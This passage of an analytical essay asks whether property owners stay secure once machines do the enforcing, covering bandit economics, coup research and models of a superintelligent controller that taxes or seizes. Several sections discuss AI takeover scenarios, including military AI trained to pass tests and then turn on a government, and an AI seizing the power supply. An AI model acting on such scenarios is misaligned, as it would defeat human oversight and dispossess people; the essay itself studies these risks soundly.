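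These criticisms weaken the claim that miners created secure property without a state. They do less to weaken the claim that equal force produces fairly equal shares, since a miner who lost one plot could still take another. But only miners with comparable force shared in that equality. The first state legislature charged foreign miners $20 a month for the right to dig, and those who didn't pay could be evicted. The gold rush also provides little evidence about how a shareholder would fare against a controller, because no single miner could outfight the rest of his camp.

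### Goods allocated by strength alone

Piccione and Rubinstein (2007), in *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, consider the opposite case, in which people are unequal in strength and strength alone decides who gets what. They rank everyone from strongest to weakest, and anyone can take whatever he likes from anyone weaker without using up any resources. The strongest person chooses the goods he wants most, the next strongest chooses from what is left, and so on. If five people share 100 loaves and nobody can eat more than 30, the three strongest get 30 each, the fourth gets 10 and the fifth gets nothing.

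Piccione and Rubinstein prove that such an outcome always exists. Under standard assumptions it is also unique and efficient, meaning that nobody could be made better off without making somebody else worse off. Economists often praise competitive markets for the same efficiency. Rubinstein described the model as a rhetorical exercise, meant to show how little that praise establishes. He thought the fair comparison was between the initial distribution of strength in a jungle and the initial distribution of wealth in a market.

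The weak get something in this model only because there is a limit to how much the strong can consume. Piccione and Rubinstein acknowledge that without this limit, the strongest would take everything. They defend it by arguing that people's needs are finite, but they add that people also want wealth for influence and status, which the model leaves out. A controller might be even harder to satisfy, because it could use almost any amount of land and energy to build more machines. If it chose to do so, the weakest person would get nothing even in a very rich economy.

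A stronger party can also take property without visible force. Rubinstein notes that when everyone knows who is stronger, the weaker person may hand over his goods without resisting. Richter and Rubinstein (2024), in a later chapter also called *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, mention softer kinds of power, such as rank, seniority and the ability to persuade. A controller whose machines were persuasive enough might take an owner's property by persuading her to give it up.

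### Defence, destruction and outside help

The contest formula treats attack and defence as equally easy. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a version, used by Grossman and a co-author, in which defenders have an advantage. If each unit put into defence counts as d units, the attacker's advantage falls from θ to θ/d. With θ at 10,000, a weaker side with enough resources would keep about 1 per cent of output. If walls, locks or encryption made defence 100 times as effective, that side would keep about 9 per cent.

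Cheap defence could help an owner protect property she holds herself, such as a house or a machine in her cellar. But her shares are a claim on a factory that someone else controls. To enforce that claim she would have to get past the company's gates, which would make her the attacker, and cheap defence would make it easier for the company to keep her out. It would therefore hurt people who hold their wealth as shares, bonds or bank deposits.

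An owner could also make her property worth less to whoever takes it. In the earlier example, a fight destroys 1 out of 100 and the weaker side has a 0.1 per cent chance of winning. Suppose the owner, who is the weaker side, can also destroy a further 60 if she is attacked. The stronger side can then expect only about 39 from fighting, so the most she could get in a settlement rises from 1.1 to 61.

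The least she could get, though, falls slightly, to about 0.04, because she too would have less left to win. If the controller made a final offer of 1, she would do better to accept it than to destroy the property. Her threat improves the terms only if the controller believes she would reject a bad offer out of anger or principle, or because she had set up a device that would act without her. She must also be able to reach the property, and the controller must be unable to replace it easily. A farmer can burn a barn, but a shareholder can't wreck a factory from home, and software with backups survives the loss of any one copy.

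All these calculations assume that each side knows how strong the other is. Uncertainty about this could protect the weaker side. In the hawk-dove game, a small chance of a ruinous loss was enough to deter a much stronger attacker. People would not need a weapon that could cause such a loss, as long as the controller couldn't rule out that they had one. But a controller with good surveillance might be able to rule that out. Relying on uncertainty would also be risky, because it causes some of the wars that settlements would otherwise prevent.

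The models also assume that each side cares only about how much it gets. A small amount of concern for the other side could change the result if the controller were rich enough. Suppose an extra dollar is worth a thousandth as much to the controller as to the shareholder. If the controller gives her welfare more than a thousandth of the weight it gives its own, it gains nothing by taking her dollar. Even a stronger party with no such concern may prefer taxing people to taking everything they own if it expects to deal with them for years.

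Finally, the models leave out allies who might help the weaker side. If an ally as strong as the controller defended the shareholder, she and the ally would have an even chance of winning a fight. With 100 at stake and a fight that destroys 1, they could insist on at least 49.5 between them. But she would get at most 1.1 without the ally, so it could charge her 48 of the 49.5 and still leave her better off. The ally would protect her from the controller, but how much she kept would then depend on the ally.

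## What changes when machines do the enforcing?

Most owners today rely on the state to defend their property, and the state acts through people. For a shareholder to recover an unpaid dividend, clerks, judges, bank staff and police officers would all have to do their part, and any of them could refuse, go on strike, take a bribe or warn the company. This makes enforcement slow and sometimes corrupt, but it also prevents anyone from using the state's force unless a great many people cooperate.

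### Why rulers have to keep their guards loyal

The problem is easiest to see in dictatorships, where rulers hold power largely by force. Svolik (2012) explains in *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators* that police and security agencies handle everyday repression but lack the people, equipment and training to stop tens of thousands of protesters. Only the army can do that. Yet the weapons and privileges that let soldiers put down a revolt also let them remove the ruler, so a ruler who keeps the army weak to avoid a coup is left vulnerable to mass protest.

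Tunisia's presidents chose to keep the army small, badly equipped and out of politics. When protests overwhelmed the police in January 2011, the army's chief of staff, by Svolik's account, defied an order to help the police, and President Ben Ali fled. Cuban governments after 1933, by contrast, depended on the army to keep order. In 1936 the president vetoed a bill that would have given the army a bigger role in rural schools. The army chief, Fulgencio Batista, asked Congress to impeach the president, and Congress did so because it expected a coup if it refused.

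Between these extremes, rulers and soldiers test each other with threats, and sometimes one side goes too far. Svolik (2013) therefore predicts in *Contracting on Violence* that armies intervene most often where the population poses a moderate threat, and he finds support for this in data on military interventions. According to figures that Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) cite, almost half of all leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 involved the military.

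*Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (Paine 2022) points out that soldiers can let a ruler fall without staging a coup, by declining to defend him. A competent army often survives a change of regime, so it has little reason to save the old one unless the rebels threaten the whole elite. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev 2015) argues that armies are less dangerous to governments than they look, because soldiers who overthrow a government must then fight whatever enemy it was facing. Both arguments depend on what soldiers expect to happen to them afterwards, so a machine that didn't care what happened to it would have no such reason to desert or to stay.

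One of the best-documented refusals to fire took place in Petrograd in 1917. On 26 February, by the old Russian calendar, soldiers of the Volynsky regiment shot at demonstrators. The next morning they refused to go out again, killed their commander and called on neighbouring regiments to join them. Tens of thousands of soldiers had changed sides by that evening, and the tsar abdicated three days later.

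This did not make property safer. In the autumn of 1917 the Bolsheviks took power with the help of many of the city's soldiers, and at once abolished private ownership of land without compensation. Human guards limit what a ruler can do to the people those guards come from. Those people may not be the property owners, and a large landowner at the time would have been better off with machine guards.

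### Guard labor and mass armies

In *Guard Labor* (2006), the economists Samuel Bowles and Arjun Jayadev tried to count the people who do this work. They defined guard labor as the work a society devotes to exercising power, which includes enforcing contracts and defending property. Their broadest measure covers police, soldiers, court and prison staff, private guards, weapons makers and workplace supervisors. It also covers prisoners and the unemployed, on the theory that fear of unemployment disciplines those who have jobs. By this measure, guard labor came to about a quarter of the American labour force in the early 2000s. They also found more of it in more unequal countries.

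The total depends heavily on who is included. Supervisors train and coordinate people as well as disciplining them, and an unemployed person isn't guarding anything. In a later article, Bowles and Jayadev used a narrower list, without supervisors, prisoners or the unemployed, and counted 5.2 million Americans in 2011, or 3 to 4 per cent of the labour force. Even this count includes soldiers whose main job is to deter foreign states. The link with inequality is only a correlation, and the causation could run in either direction.

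The difference between the two counts matters more than either total for understanding the effect of automation. Full automation would eliminate most of the jobs in the broad count without replacing them with machine guards, since a factory with no workers needs no foremen. The few million people on the narrow list are the ones who could stop a government by refusing to do their jobs.

Governments have sometimes had to pay for that cooperation out of rich people's property. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, in *Taxing the Rich* (2016), compared taxes in twenty countries over two centuries. They found that top rates rose most where governments mobilised mass armies, and that the spread of the vote had much less effect on its own. The top rate of American income tax rose from 7 per cent in 1913 to 77 per cent in 1918. Scheve and Stasavage attribute the wartime increases to a demand for fairness,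 because people argued that if the state conscripted poor men to fight, it should conscript the wealth of the rich as well.

Scheve and Stasavage argue that states did not tax the rich heavily during the world wars simply because the wars were expensive and the rich had the money. Earlier wars with smaller armies were expensive too and did not bring comparable taxes. There are few mass wars to compare, so it is hard to rule out other causes, such as the growth of labour parties in the same decades. But if Scheve and Stasavage are right, a state that fights with machines has less reason to tax large fortunes. The very rich would keep more of their money, and someone with a few shares, who gains more from public spending than she pays in tax, would probably lose.

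### How many people have to agree

Automated force reduces the number of people who have to cooperate for an order to be carried out. Suppose a government can confiscate shares only if 20 senior officials and commanders all cooperate, and each has a 95 per cent chance of cooperating, whatever the others do. The chance that all 20 cooperate is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. If machines replace all but two of them, the chance rises to about 90 per cent.

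As in Petrograd, a soldier is more likely to refuse an order once he expects others to, so refusal can spread through a whole garrison in a day. Fear can also prevent refusal throughout a garrison. A government can dismiss those who refuse, but this takes time and warns others. If machines do the enforcing, there may be nobody to dismiss.

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine expect AI armies to be more centralised than human ones, because fewer people have to agree before the army acts. They also expect control over AI armies to be tighter, because code can set out who may order what, whereas human armies rely on custom. They are unsure whether coups would become easier on balance. A president could use tight control to keep out a rebellious general, but could also use it to stay in office illegally.

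Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar are more worried. Their 2025 report *AI-enabled coups* argues that a very small group, or even one person, could seize power in an established democracy. A head of state might openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. The head of an AI company might secretly train military systems to be loyal to him, so that they pass the army's tests but later turn on the government. Or a few officials might keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for hacking, planning and designing weapons until nobody could stop these officials.

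The historical half of this argument is strong, since coups have always needed people to carry them out. The other half is a forecast about systems that did not exist when the argument was made, and it assumes they would hand power to the person who ordered the coup. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* objected that the leader of such a coup would have to trust the AI to seize power and couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time, which would make it very easy for a system with other aims to take power for itself.

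This is Svolik's dilemma with machines as the guards, and it might make a cautious ruler hesitate to replace his soldiers. But the dilemma weakens as developers get better at making AI systems do what their operators want. The same research that prevents a takeover by machines would therefore make a takeover by their operator easier, and the shareholder could lose her dividend either way.

### Cheaper enforcement and wider surveillance

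Machines would also make each act of enforcement cheaper. Suppose it takes $3,000 worth of lawyers' and officers' time to recover a debt. Suing over $500 would lose money, so small creditors have to rely on their debtors' honesty and concern for their reputations. If machine courts and bailiffs cut the cost to $3, anyone could profitably sue over $500. The shareholder could profitably sue her company over a single quarter's dividend.

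Machines also make it cheaper to seize property. A government that spends $3,000 to find, seize and sell a holding has no financial reason to pursue people who own less than that. If the cost fell to $3, it could profitably take property from almost everyone. Cheap enforcement therefore makes the biggest difference to small owners, who could be protected or dispossessed depending on who commands the machines.

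Better surveillance reduces the punishment needed to deter someone. In the economist Gary Becker's model of crime, a thief compares what he would gain with the penalty times the chance of getting caught. If the police catch one thief in 50, the penalty has to be more than 50 times the gain, but if they catch every thief, it only has to be slightly larger than the gain. A state with perfect surveillance could protect property with mild fines and hardly any prisons.

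In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) calls it "perfect enforcement" when AI agents discover and penalise even the smallest offence. He thinks this would probably change people's relationship with the law for the worse. Laws today leave room for resistance because the authorities miss most violations. Under perfect enforcement, civil disobedience could become impossible, and people who wanted to challenge a law in court might be punished before a judge heard their case.

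Property law has sometimes grown out of tolerated violations. Congress, for example, eventually accepted the claims of California's trespassing gold miners. If the army in 1849 had used machines that could find and remove every trespasser, there would have been no miners' codes for Congress to accept. That might have been better for Native Californians, whom the miners drove off the land, but only if the government, which had just taken California from Mexico, had ordered the machines to protect them.

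Perfect enforcement is also only as good as the rules being enforced. Kolt warns that AI systems could write new rules faster than people can learn them, give reasons that nobody can follow, or demand precautions that no human could take. Suppose the law said that shareholders who broke a reporting rule forfeited their shares, and the rule changed every night. A shareholder could then lose all their shares through a lawful procedure. Kolt thinks rules that adapted continuously, with no general or public form, would be arbitrary power rather than law.

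Errors could also spread further. Kolt expects developers to build most legal AI agents on a handful of underlying models, so agents in different offices would share biases. Suppose a registry, a court and a bailiff each wrongly approve a seizure once in 100 cases. If their mistakes are independent, all three will wrongly approve the same seizure once in a million cases, but if the mistakes come from a flaw in a model they all use, that could happen once in 100.

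### Who gives the final order

Orders to a human police force pass through a long chain of command, in which everyone has some discretion. Machines follow the orders of whoever can change their instructions and stop others from doing so. That could be a minister, the ministry's technicians, the company that writes the software or someone with stolen credentials, and it may not be the person with legal authority over the machines. Legal title and effective control can therefore differ for armies, as they can for shares. People might not notice the difference until two of them gave the machines conflicting orders.

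Kolt worries that companies could direct their AI agents to enforce only the laws that suit their business, and that authoritarian governments could use agents against dissent. He also describes a subtler problem, in which agents write or enforce laws that apply to the agents themselves. An agent might, for example, draft lenient rules for the cryptocurrencies it uses to trade.

Even for human officers, it is not always clear when refusing an order is right. *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis* (Maurer, 2025) describes the legal confusion that arises in the United States if a senior commander disobeys an apparently lawful presidential order to use force at home in ways that might violate people's constitutional liberties. An officer can decide by conscience when the order comes, but somebody has to decide in advance which orders machines will refuse, and that person has a power over the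 country that no single officer has had.

### Governments that need neither workers nor soldiers

People can lose their leverage without a coup. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine argue that powerful organisations look after people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and can affect whether leaders stay in power, through votes or credible threats. Governments build schools, roads and courts because educated people with secure property produce more that the government can tax. Once AI systems do the work, this spending no longer pays for itself.

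Drago and Laine named the idea after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to serve their citizens poorly, although the record of such countries is mixed. A government funded by oil still needs some people to pump it, guard it and run the ministries, while one funded by AI might need nobody. AI also does not run out. Drago and Laine expect competition between states to make the problem worse, since a country that taxed its AI companies to support its population could fall behind one that didn't.

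Drago and Laine doubt that a lasting preference for human service, which Imas expected in some jobs, would help much. Parents may want human teachers and still not get them, because the parents would have no wages to pay for schools and the state would no longer need educated workers.

The argument is less clear about owners. Drago and Laine predict that landlords and energy companies will make more money than ever, and that people who start with capital will have a permanent advantage. But they also count courts that protect property among the things governments provide to make people productive. A government funded by corporate taxes has a reason to protect companies, but much less reason to protect their shareholders, because a company owes the same corporate tax whoever receives its dividends. If its managers cancelled the shareholder's 1,000 shares and issued them to themselves, the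 treasury would lose little or nothing.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, gives a broader version of the argument. They write that elections are the most visible way of keeping a government in line with what people want, but that its need for people's labour, taxes and military service may matter more. They emphasise two ways in which relying on police and soldiers limits a government. It has to avoid antagonising them or doing too much harm to the part of the population they come from, and they can refuse particular orders. Automation weakens both limits, and better surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it begins.

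People could lose influence over the state without anyone intending it, even if each AI system did exactly what its operators asked. Governments would automate to keep up with rival states, to save money and to have officials who don't take bribes or build up power of their own. In the milder outcome, there is less crime and corruption, public services are better and people still vote, but their votes have little influence on policy because AI systems draft, interpret and carry out the laws. In the worse outcome, the state treats people as a nuisance or a security risk.

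Kulveit and colleagues also consider whether governments, markets and culture might keep one another in check. They doubt it, because their influence on one another can be harmful as easily as helpful. Tobacco companies, for instance, used their money for decades to influence policy and public opinion. Fixing a problem in one can also create a weakness in another. A state that replaced lost wages with a basic income would create the dependence that worried Imas.

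In such a world, the shareholder might not be able to say when she lost her property. Her name could stay in the registry while new rules let the company keep more of its profits, issue more shares to others and raise the cost of bringing a claim. Each rule might have a reasonable justification. She could vote against the government that passed them, but many people without shares could vote too, and they might prefer that the money went to them.

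### Are people's needs protected only by their usefulness?

Governments already support people from whom they expect no work, taxes or military service, such as the severely disabled and the very old. Drago and Laine give three reasons why states came to care more about their people over the past few centuries. Moral ideas changed after the Enlightenment, societies grew rich enough to help, and states gained from having free and educated citizens. Automation removes only the third reason, and it strengthens the second by making help much cheaper. If moral ideas were the main reason, the curse would be mild.

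Nobody has separated these causes. Pensioners vote, and they have children who work, so their treatment is weak evidence of how a government would treat a population with no leverage at all. The moral ideas also spread during centuries when rulers needed people, and those ideas might weaken once that need ends. Still, laws and habits can outlast the conditions that produced them. The argument from incentives helps explain why a government might stop protecting people, but it is less useful for predicting when that would happen.

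Human enforcers are also easy to overrate. Soldiers and officials carried out every mass confiscation of the past, and the famous refusals were rare exceptions. *Preventive Repression* (2018) models how security agents can exploit their position to gain political influence or enrich themselves. In a country where the police demand bribes from shopkeepers, a shopkeeper might be much safer with machines. Machine enforcement could almost eliminate the petty theft and extortion that tend to occur under human enforcement. But it could also remove the resistance that humans tend to put up to very large abuses, leaving nothing to stop a confiscation that the controller had decided on.

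Another doubt concerns timing. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual accounts and notes that they all assume technology advances without interruption while people slowly lose influence. A war, a financial crash or a serious accident could interrupt the process while people still had jobs, votes and relatives in the army, and they could use that leverage to stop it. They could equally respond to the crisis by giving the government more machines. The leverage would also help them only if they realised in time that they were going to lose it.

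Finally, designers might build machine guards that refuse unlawful orders, perhaps more reliably than soldiers do. Rulers could then still face some restraint after human discretion is lost, so long as somebody other than the ruler decides which orders the machines refuse. Whether designers can build such guards, and who would make them do so, is a separate problem.

### Who commands whom in late 2026

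People still do most of the enforcing. Speed cameras generate fines, software helps police identify faces, and some drones in Ukraine can steer themselves to a target after an operator has picked it. But governments need people for almost every arrest, eviction and judgment. In October 2026, a president who wanted to confiscate his opponents' shares would have to persuade many officials.

AI has moved a little further into lawmaking. Kolt reports that a Brazilian city passed an AI-drafted ordinance in 2023, that the United Arab Emirates plans to use AI to write national laws, and that the American Department of Transportation reportedly plans to use it to write regulations. Some American federal judges use it for research and drafting. A person still signs the result in all these cases, but the signature means less if that person can't check the work.

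Governments have more power over AI companies than the companies have over them. A government can fine a company, cut off its customers or imprison its managers, and no AI company has police of its own. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. Kolt notes that both laws cover the risk that a model does something that would be a crime, such as murder, assault or extortion, if a person did it.

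Much of the rest is voluntary. In September 2026, leading American AI companies signed an accord with the White House promising to police themselves through internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported. No court can enforce the accord. A company that broke its promise would risk the president's anger but would not break the law, so the accord depends on whether this government, or the next one, chooses to hold the companies to it.

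Governments can also exceed their own laws, as the American government did when it threatened to cut Anthropic off from other companies' Pentagon work. Anthropic's refusal to sell on the government's terms resembles a soldier's refusal to fire. It mattered because the government wanted a system it could not easily build itself. Such refusals protect the public only while the state needs the company, and only if the company's reasons are good. Unlike a regiment, a company can be bought, replaced by a competitor or nationalised.

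Some kinds of property already depend more on computer security than on police. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had broken into the systems of real organisations during security tests. Laws against hacking did not stop the agents. The agents were not trying to take anyone's savings, and people could still shut them down, so these incidents fell well short of expropriation. But the shareholder's 1,000 shares are an entry in a database that she can't guard herself. If an intruder changes the name beside them, a court can help her only if somebody notices the change, has kept a copy the intruder could not reach, and can still shut the intruder out.

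## Would a stronger party protect owners because they are productive?

A ruler who could take everything his subjects own may still leave them a good part of it, because people who expect to keep some of what they produce will go on producing. He can then collect something every year instead of everything once. Economists have used this reasoning to explain how states began, and one economist has applied it to superintelligent machines. It doesn't depend on the ruler being kind or his subjects being strong, so the same incentive could protect even a defenceless shareholder, provided she contributed something to production.

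### Roving and stationary bandits

The economist Mancur Olson got the idea from a book about China in the 1920s, when warlords ruled much of the country. One warlord, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed the people in his territory heavily, but most of them apparently preferred him to White Wolf, a bandit who robbed a district and moved on. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) asked why people would prefer a thief who stayed and kept taking from them.

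A roving bandit won't be there for the next harvest, so he has no reason to leave a farmer any grain. Farmers who expect to lose everything plant little, and soon there is little to steal. A stationary bandit, who settles in one place and keeps other thieves out, gets more by taking a regular share, because farmers plant more when they know what they will keep. He also has reason to stop people from killing his taxpayers, and to pay for things like roads if they raise output enough.

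How much a ruler spends depends on his stake in the output of the people he rules, which Olson called his encompassing interest. A ruler who collects a third of any rise in national income will keep spending on roads and courts until another dollar would add only three dollars to that income, because his share would then just cover the dollar he spent. Olson compared such a ruler to a rancher who guards and waters his cattle rather than to a wolf.

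A ruler who protects owners because they are productive still takes as much from them as he can. Olson's ruler raises the tax rate until a further increase would shrink output so much that he would collect less. McGuire and Olson (1998), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, likewise conclude that a bandit who can hold a territory gains by limiting his rate of theft. The best rate for him depends on how strongly output responds to the share people keep. Suppose output is 100 × (1 − t)^e, where t is the tax rate and e measures the response. The ruler then collects the most at t = 1/(1 + e).

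| Response of output (e) | Ruler's best tax rate | Output | Ruler collects | People keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 91% | 78.7 | 71.5 | 7.2 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 95.5 | 94.5 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 100% | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Farmers who work less when they keep less of what they produce belong near the top of the table, while a factory that runs itself belongs near the bottom, no matter who receives the dividends.

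Olson added that a ruler who expects to fall soon will confiscate any asset worth more than the taxes he could collect on it in his remaining time. He also argued that a democratic majority would tax less than an autocrat, because high taxes reduce the incomes its members earn. Under full automation, voters without shares would have no such incomes, so they would lack this reason to keep taxes low.

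All this assumes a ruler who wants revenue. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson's ruler behaves much like a profit-maximising business, while Stalin and Mao were stationary but did not behave that way. A controller with some other aim would protect producers only as far as their output served that aim.

### Armed groups in eastern Congo

Researchers can rarely study how bandits settle down, because most working states formed before anyone collected statistics on them. Eastern Congo is an exception. For *On the origin of states* (Sanchez de la Sierra, 2015), the economist Raúl Sánchez de la Sierra organised teams that worked with village elders and households in 380 war-torn areas to compile a village-by-village history of the armed groups there.

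Sánchez de la Sierra (2020), in *On the Origins of the State*, found that when demand rose for two minerals, these groups settled where they could tax each one. Coltan, an ore used in electronics, is bulky and hard to hide. When demand for it rose, armed groups settled at the coltan mines, offered protection and collected their own customs duties. Gold is easy to hide, so a tax at the mine would miss much of it. When demand for gold rose, the groups settled in the villages where miners spent their earnings, and set up taxes, mining visas and administrations there.

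Villagers were better off with a stationary bandit, whether he came from a militia or the Congolese army. But Sánchez de la Sierra cautions that armed groups build state-like functions to expropriate more effectively, and that whether people benefit depends on what the groups want.

A later study tested what happens when the bandit loses his stake. By 2009 armed groups were taxing, administering and protecting various remote villages. An international military operation then made regular taxation impossible for them. Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues report in *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* that the rebels turned to plundering the people they had been taxing. In an earlier version of the study, *On the Ends of the State*, they conclude that armed groups refrain from arbitrary theft only if they can expect to keep stealing from the same place for a long time. The plundering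 is what Olson would have predicted, though revenge or a sudden need for cash might produce a similar pattern.

The shareholder's position differs from the villagers' in two ways. Her shares are on a registry, which makes them even harder to hide than coltan. The armed groups also needed miners to get coltan, while the company could go on producing without her.

### Thompson's superintelligent thief

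In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, extends Olson's argument to a machine far more capable than any human. He assumes that the machine gives no weight to human welfare. It needs zinc to make paperclips, and it can either buy or steal the zinc from the people who own it. Thompson then weakens people's position step by step.

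At first people can still punish theft through their governments, for instance by cutting off the machine's electricity. The machine will trade rather than steal if it expects punishment. But people will punish a theft only if doing so harms them less than putting up with it. If a theft does them 10 units of harm and punishing it would do them 30, they will let it go, and if the machine knows this, it will steal. Governments might well decide that one shareholder's $20,000 a year isn't worth a fight with a superintelligence.

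In the next case, the machine is too strong to punish, but equally strong rivals control nearby territory. If it takes everything, some people will move part of their zinc production to a rival that takes less. A patient machine will therefore take little enough that people stay. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". The competition protects people who can take their productive capacity with them. A shareholder who crosses a border leaves the factory behind, and a rival has little reason to compete for someone who brings nothing it can use. Thompson acknowledges that the rivals might also collude.

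### When taxing pays better than seizing

In the third case people have nowhere to go, and a single machine can do as it likes. Thompson argues that its encompassing interest will still restrain it. Let S be what it gains in the year it seizes everything, T the tax it could collect every year instead, and s what it can take in each year after a seizure, when people have little reason to produce. Its discount factor is δ. Taxing for ever is worth

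T + δT + δ²T + … = T / (1 − δ),

and seizing is worth

S + δs / (1 − δ).

Taxing is therefore at least as good when

T / (1 − δ) ≥ S + δs / (1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

Suppose S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10. The condition becomes 90δ ≥ 60, so the machine taxes if its discount factor is at least two-thirds (about 0.667). At 0.95, taxing is worth 800 and seizing 290. If the machine also had a 30 per cent chance each year of losing power for good, its discount factor would effectively fall to 0.95 × 0.7, or 0.665, and it would seize. The armed groups in Congo were in a similar position when they lost the ability to tax.

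Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. Some safety researchers have proposed training AI systems to care only about the near future, but he warns that this could backfire by making a powerful system seize what it can.

Suppose instead that the property consists of machines that run without their owners. A seizure then hardly reduces output, so s might be 90. The condition becomes 10δ ≥ 60, which would require a δ of at least 6, but a discount factor can't exceed 1. This case breaks the assumption in Thompson's model that T exceeds s, because a year's taxes now bring in less than half as much as a year's takings after a seizure. At a discount factor of 0.95, taxing is still worth 800, but seizing is now worth 1,810. The gap widens as the controller becomes more patient, so patience no longer helps owners.

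The controller could make the assumption hold again by raising the tax. If T were 95, the condition would be 10δ ≥ 5, and any controller with a discount factor of at least 0.5 would rather tax than seize. The shareholder would stay on the registry but keep only $1,000 of her $20,000.

The condition also limits what owners keep. If S is the whole of a year's output, they keep S − T, which can't be more than δ(S − s). A purely self-interested controller will therefore leave owners no more than the discounted value of what it would lose next year by dispossessing them. At a discount factor of 0.95, that limit is 85.5 for people whose output collapses after a seizure and 9.5 for the owners of machines that keep running.

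### Payment in advance

Thompson's last case looks the worst for people. The machine has only one chance to take their zinc, perhaps because other machines may get it later, so it has no stake in their future. His solution, borrowed from Peter Leeson's work on bandits in precolonial west central Africa, is for people to produce only what they need for themselves, which leaves almost nothing to steal. If the machine wants more, it has to pay first and wait for them to produce it. Suppose trade is worth 40 to the machine when the zinc arrives, and ignoring people is worth 30 now. The machine will pay in advance if it values the later payoff at least 75 per cent (30/40) as much as the same payoff today.

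Miners have leverage over the controller because they can stop working, and the controller cannot seize zinc that nobody has mined. Shareholders in an automated economy lack this leverage because they have no work to withhold, so production would continue even if every shareholder in the country held out for payment.

Thompson also considers slavery. A patient machine that owned people would feed them, educate them and look after their health if that increased what it could get out of them over time. So even if his argument holds, a machine's self-interest may protect people's ability to work without protecting their property.

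He thinks a machine that needed nothing people had would have little reason to steal, and that people might pay it to limit pollution and other harm. But a machine could do without people's work and still want the land under their houses. And people could pay it only with things it wanted and had not already taken.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if sanctions, escape and patience all fail at once, which is true within his model. Under full automation, however, his assumption that output collapses after a seizure matters more than any of these three. He defends that assumption in a footnote by appealing to comparative advantage.

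### Would people's work still be worth something?

Economists use comparative advantage to explain why someone who is better at everything still gains from trade. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein give an example in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). A tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, while an accountant needs a full hour and charges $300. Doing the return herself would cost the lawyer $500 in lost fees, so she hires the accountant.

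A superintelligence might hire people for the same reason. Suppose it needs an hour of computing time to direct a robot through a day's maintenance in a data centre. If it could earn $50 by using that hour for research, it would pay a person up to $50 to do the maintenance. It would pay more as its research became more productive. This is why Salib and Goldstein think human work could stay valuable long after machines are better at everything.

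But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a person enough pay to live on. If chips became so plentiful that the hour was worth only $2, the machine would pay at most $2, which wouldn't buy a day's food. Food could also become more expensive, because people need land and energy that machines can use too. If the resources that keep someone alive for a day would earn a machine $60 in another use, a job worth $50 can't pay for them.

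Salib and Goldstein accept this. An AI system that was short of chips might hire many people, since human labor doesn't require chips. One that was short of energy would do the work itself, because it would need less energy than people do, and it would have an incentive to take over the world's power supply and let people starve. Olson similarly argued that hunter-gatherers had little reason to keep slaves, because captives could not gather enough beyond their own food to justify guarding them.

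If the cost of using a machine includes the value of other work it could have done, then under full automation nobody can, by definition, earn a living by working, except from customers who will pay extra for a human. So the disagreement is over whether full automation will happen. Salib and Goldstein think people may keep an advantage for some time in jobs that need dexterity or for which training data is hard to collect, but they don't expect it to last for ever.

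Even if people could still find well-paid work, that would do little to protect the property of someone who lives off investments. If the controller badly needed people to maintain its data centres, it could take a shareholder's shares and offer her a job. She would probably work more than before, because she would have nothing else to live on. Comparative advantage gives the controller reason to keep workers alive, healthy and willing to work. It gives the controller reason to respect their savings only if taking those savings would make people work less, for example because people who can't keep what they save have less reason to earn it.

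### Would seizure ruin investment?

When a government seizes one company, other owners expect to be next. They spend their money, move it abroad or stop building. Thompson notes that a ruler may therefore gain by committing to a fixed tax schedule, a cap on its share or a fair procedure before it takes anything.

A government's need for investors protects owners best before the machines exist. Nobody will pay for a $10 billion data centre that they expect to lose, so a government that wants data centres has to convince investors that it won't take them. Once the data centres are running, it needs investors only for the next round of building. If the machines can build that round and their income can fund it, the government doesn't need investors at all. Suppose the shareholder reinvests $5,000 of her $20,000 each year and lives on the rest. A controller that took the whole $20,000 could reinvest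 all of it, so the economy might grow faster without her.

The controller could still gain more by leaving firms in private hands if private owners made the economy grow faster than it could by itself. In the earlier case, the controller can collect 40 a year in tax or seize 100 now and take 90 next year. If the tax grows by 5 per cent a year because private owners run things well, and the takings from seized firms grow by 3 per cent, the tax would overtake those takings after about four decades. A controller with a discount factor of 0.94 would rather tax, because taxing is worth about 3,080 and seizing about 2,760. With a discount factor of 0.90, it would seize, because seizing is worth about 1,210 and taxing about 730.

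So a lasting growth advantage of two percentage points could protect owners from a very patient controller, even though their machines ran without them. This is the best reply to the case in which s is 90, but it works only if the advantage comes from private ownership and not merely from good management.

### Would AI managers know enough?

In 1945, Friedrich Hayek gave the classic reason to expect such an advantage. He argued that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people, each of whom knows things about a particular place, machine or customer that no central planner could collect. Prices let them use one another's knowledge without having to share it.

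Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* uses this idea to argue that AI workers should be free to choose their own jobs and keep their pay. Without wages to guide them, it warns, the AI equivalents of Einstein could end up answering customer complaints. It cites Markevich and Zhuravskaya, who found that ending serfdom raised Russia's total output by nearly 18 per cent and its industrial output by at least 39 per cent.

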